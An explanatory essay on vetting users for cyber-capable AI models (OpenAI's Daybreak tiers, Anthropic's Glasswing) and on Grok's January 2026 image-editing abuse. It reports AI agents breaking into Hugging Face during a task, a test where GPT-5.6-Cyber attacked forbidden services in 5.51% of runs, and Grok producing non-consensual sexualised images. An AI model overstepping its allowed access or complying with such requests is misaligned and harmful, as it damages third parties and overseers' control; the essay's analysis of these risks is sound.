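An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a small device used to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an outside company, Persona, runs the identity check, which includes a government identity document and signals such as the state of the person's device.

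The document links the account to a real person when they apply. The key makes it harder for anyone else to use the account later, because a stolen password alone wouldn't let them in. But the key does nothing to stop an approved person who lends out their access or has lied about their plans.

Organisations go through a similar check on the business, and then OpenAI itself reviews whether they are suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds several technical conditions. A company with Red access must make employees log in through its central system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts automated requests only from network addresses that the company has listed beforehand. Access is off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. A company of 5,000 employees can therefore limit the risky capability to the ten who need it.

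OpenAI keeps monitoring users after approving them. Automated systems look for suspicious activity and can suspend access while OpenAI reviews it. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, legitimate research may occasionally trigger a suspension, and customers can ask for their access back before the seven-day period ends. If a company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole company can lose access because of one suspicious user.

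Seven days is a long time for a team in the middle of an attack, so the team would need another model ready. But monitoring also makes it safer to approve people, because OpenAI can limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity, the same as Sol. It gave the next specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, a rating of Critical, the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that its coming models might reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), which covered that warning, described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly.

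OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a Critical rating, then released it to the public in September with safeguards. OpenAI (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed and its first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-5.6-Cyber has a lower rating but is available only to vetted organisations. The Next Web pointed out in August that the framework governs how capable a model is and leaves open who may use it. OpenAI evidently decides who may use a model partly by how much the model refuses.

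A comparison of Astra with GPT-6 Cyber supports this reading. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. However, Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that outside testers at Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model got past the best-protected targets in OpenAI's own tests.

Checking users also does nothing to prevent accidents. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. They were working for OpenAI, which would have passed any identity check. OpenAI later built a test that gives an agent a hard assignment and access to easily hacked services that the agent isn't allowed to touch. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of those services in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%.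 When OpenAI added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero.

The test deliberately gives the agent opportunities to misbehave, so 5.51% overstates how often GPT-5.6-Cyber would do so in ordinary use. That rate is still uncomfortably high for a model whose users mostly want it to carry out attacks. OpenAI advises them to run it in a sandbox without access to live systems or the open internet.

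### What defenders gain

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that vetted researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. That is more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, though differences in how the two studies were run may explain some of the increase.

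Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has released fixes for many of the 81. Anthropic's first vetted programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Its partners found many flaws, but six months later Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If software maintainers can check and repair only 20 flaws a month and a model finds 500, most of them stay open.

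The benefit of fewer refusals is harder to measure. SpecterOps, a security company and early customer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. But OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and the earlier models may have failed partly because they were less capable, not only because they refused. A fair trial would give comparable jobs to professionals with Standard, Blue and Red access and count the flaws they fixed.

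### How Anthropic reserved Mythos

Anthropic at first restricted access more tightly than OpenAI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Nobody else could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their systems before models of similar ability spread, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits to help them.

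General users later received Fable 5, the safeguarded form of Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three levels. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, while approved security teams get its strongest models with fewer blocks. The original Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access level. Google also runs a vetted programme, with its Gemini 4 Argon model, so by the autumn all three companies were screening security professionals in much the same way.

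### Small organisations and mistaken approvals

A freelance tester who checks the computers of small medical clinics couldn't apply for Daybreak Red, which isn't open to individuals. Blue access would give the freelancer Sol, the model that completed 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests. OpenAI also restricts ordinary Daybreak access to a team's internal work and directs companies that sell security services to a separate partner programme.

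OpenAI does have a reason to treat the freelancer differently from a bank. Suppose p is the chance that an applicant means harm, b is the benefit if an honest applicant gets access, and h is the extra damage if a harmful one does. Approving the applicant does more good than harm on average if

(1 − p) · b > p · h, or p < b ÷ (b + h)

Suppose, using invented figures, that access saves an honest applicant 100 hours of work and lets a harmful one cause damage that takes 100,000 hours to repair. OpenAI should then approve an applicant only if the chance of harmful intent is below about 0.1%. A bank with a security department and a legal team might easily show that its chance is lower. The freelancer may be just as honest, but an identity document and a few references might not be enough for OpenAI to get its estimate below 0.5%.

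If monitoring lets OpenAI detect misuse early enough to prevent 90% of the damage, h falls to 10,000 hours and the threshold rises to about 1%, so the freelancer qualifies. Better monitoring would let OpenAI accept smaller applicants without taking on more risk, as long as a serious attack doesn't succeed within the first few hours.

OpenAI will make some mistakes wherever it sets the threshold. If it approved 10,000 applicants and one in 1,000 meant harm, ten malicious people would have the full model. An honest company can also lose control of its access. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reports that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, but does not describe what they did with it. Every approved organisation adds employees, contractors and computers that an attacker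 could target.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving small organisations the results of a strong model instead of the model itself. Anthropic scans open-source projects for free if they sign up. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model would work inside Anthropic's own security product and later inside its partners' tools. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their services. A clinic could then learn about the flaws in its own server without being able to use the model to look for flaws in someone else's. The freelancer would gain much less, since the service does part of the job the clinic used to pay for.

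### When the seller decides who qualifies

When OpenAI launched its first specialist model, a company representative said that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Any vetting programme does some of this, because a security company with GPT-6 Cyber has an advantage over a rival that is still waiting. Besides identity and purpose, OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field, according to its help page. Large firms can meet this standard more easily.

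OpenAI sells the product it vets people for. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, which could lead it to approve a large customer too readily or to favour customers over competitors. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access, but an outside check would be more reassuring. For instance, an auditor could sample approvals and rejections and publish how often comparable applicants got different answers.

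Governments could do the vetting, as they do for explosives and some medicines, but they would need technical staff and would probably take longer. They also run their own hacking operations, so their choices wouldn't be neutral. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set common rules for access, so a small firm wouldn't have to prove itself separately to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

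### Grok's image editor in January 2026

In late December 2025, X gave users a simple way to have Grok alter images that other people had posted. Many users asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The people in the pictures had not agreed to this, and some were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of 4.6 million images. The New York Times separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both estimates are limited because they count images by how they look. The campaign group included adults in swimwear and did not separate altered photographs of real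 people from images of invented ones, so the number of victims is unknown. Even if only one in 20 of the three million images showed a real person without consent, there would be 150,000 such images.

X changed the system twice in a week, and journalists tested it each time.

| Date | What X changed | What journalists then found |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could get images by replying to Grok on X | Free users could still alter images with X's edit button and in the separate Grok app |
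| 14 January | Grok's account on X would no longer put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | The separate app still made such images and videos, and users could post them on X |

Reuters ran the most systematic test. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January, just after the second change, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

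After the second change, Reuters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the flood of images seen at the start of the month. The change removed an especially damaging form of the abuse, because a picture that Grok posts under a woman's own photograph reaches her and her followers immediately. But X left the underlying ability in a related product, so people could continue by opening another app.

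Limiting Grok's image editor to subscribers did not satisfy governments or regulators. On the day the limit began, the British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and both restored access by early February. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one into Grok's developer, xAI, on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The two national blocks also took Grok away from everyone there who used it to write or translate, a large loss for the sake of stopping one function that X could have switched off separately.

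### Why payment is not vetting

A payment shows that someone has a working card but not why they want an image, and it gives the company a financial reason to keep serving them. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan before they apply for Daybreak, but it then checks their identity and can reject them.

Charging puts off some people who would abuse a free tool on impulse, and a payment card gives the police a name to start from. In the formula for expected harm, charging reduces the number of attempts, but not the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage from each success. A subscriber may also feel entitled to full use of what they pay for.

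Proper vetting of users would not have solved the problem either. A defender who wants to attack a server can show that its owner agreed to the test. For an altered photograph, the consent that matters is that of the person pictured, and a scan of the user's passport does not prove they gave it. X would have had to check consent for each image. A swimwear company could have provided signed releases from its models, but almost nobody else who used Grok in January could have shown consent.

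### When one output is the whole harm

A cyberattack usually takes many steps, and a weaker system can make the attacker fail at one of them, but a sexualised image of a real person takes only one request. The harm to that person begins as soon as Grok produces the image, and the user then only has to decide where to post it. Lowering the image quality hardly helps, because classmates will still recognise a girl in a blurry picture.

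If a safeguard randomly refuses 90% of requests to sexualise photographs of real people, a user who tries ten times still gets an image about 65% of the time. Even if it prevented 90% of three million images, 300,000 would remain. That would still be much better than doing nothing, because each image has its own victim. But refusing every such request would prevent more and barely affect honest users. Someone editing their own holiday pictures might be annoyed, whereas a clinic could lose patient records if its security tester gets no help.

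The argument for refusal is also stronger here because most of the abuse was casual. People have been able to make such images with other software for years, and determined abusers will keep using it. But before December 2025, anyone making these images had to find a program, move the photograph into it and post the result themselves. Grok let them do all this with one public reply. The number of images grew into the millions because X made the abuse easy for people who would never have taken the extra steps, and the inconvenience of other software is a real obstacle for them.

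### Open models and resold access

Criminal hackers are more willing to switch tools. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

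Vetting that requires physical keys and permitted network addresses makes a Daybreak account harder to sell, because the buyer needs more than a password. It doesn't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and never contacts OpenAI. The report also suggests that attackers don't need a restricted cyber model to do a lot of damage. If a hospital has left an old flaw unpatched, a cheap model that tries to exploit it 1,000 times will get in.

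Restricting the best model still helps when it can do something the substitutes can't. The clearest case is finding and exploiting a new flaw in well-tested software. Before Kimi K3, open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, and a gap like that gives vetted defenders time to find flaws first. If defenders repaired 100 flaws a month, an invented rate, a six-month lead would let them fix 600 before attackers had a comparable tool. The lead helps much less if repairs are slow, or if the public can get past the safeguards on an equally skilled model such as Astra.

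The restriction mainly burdens legitimate users when cheaper models can already do the work. This was the case with the exploit reported in Fable 5, which much weaker models could reproduce. An honest freelancer, like a criminal, can use an open-weight model instead, and loses only what the best model does better. But the criminal can also buy resold access, which the freelancer can't do without breaking the rules, so a strict policy can leave honest outsiders with fewer options than attackers on routine tasks.

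A developer can reduce this burden by loosening access as a model loses its lead. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to its first few customers on 5 November, it also began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every organisation with Red access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* described a similar plan to offer abilities like those of Mythos to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks. Individuals still can't apply for either of OpenAI's specialist models. GPT-5.6-Cyber would be easier to offer them, because attackers gain less from it with each new open-weight release.
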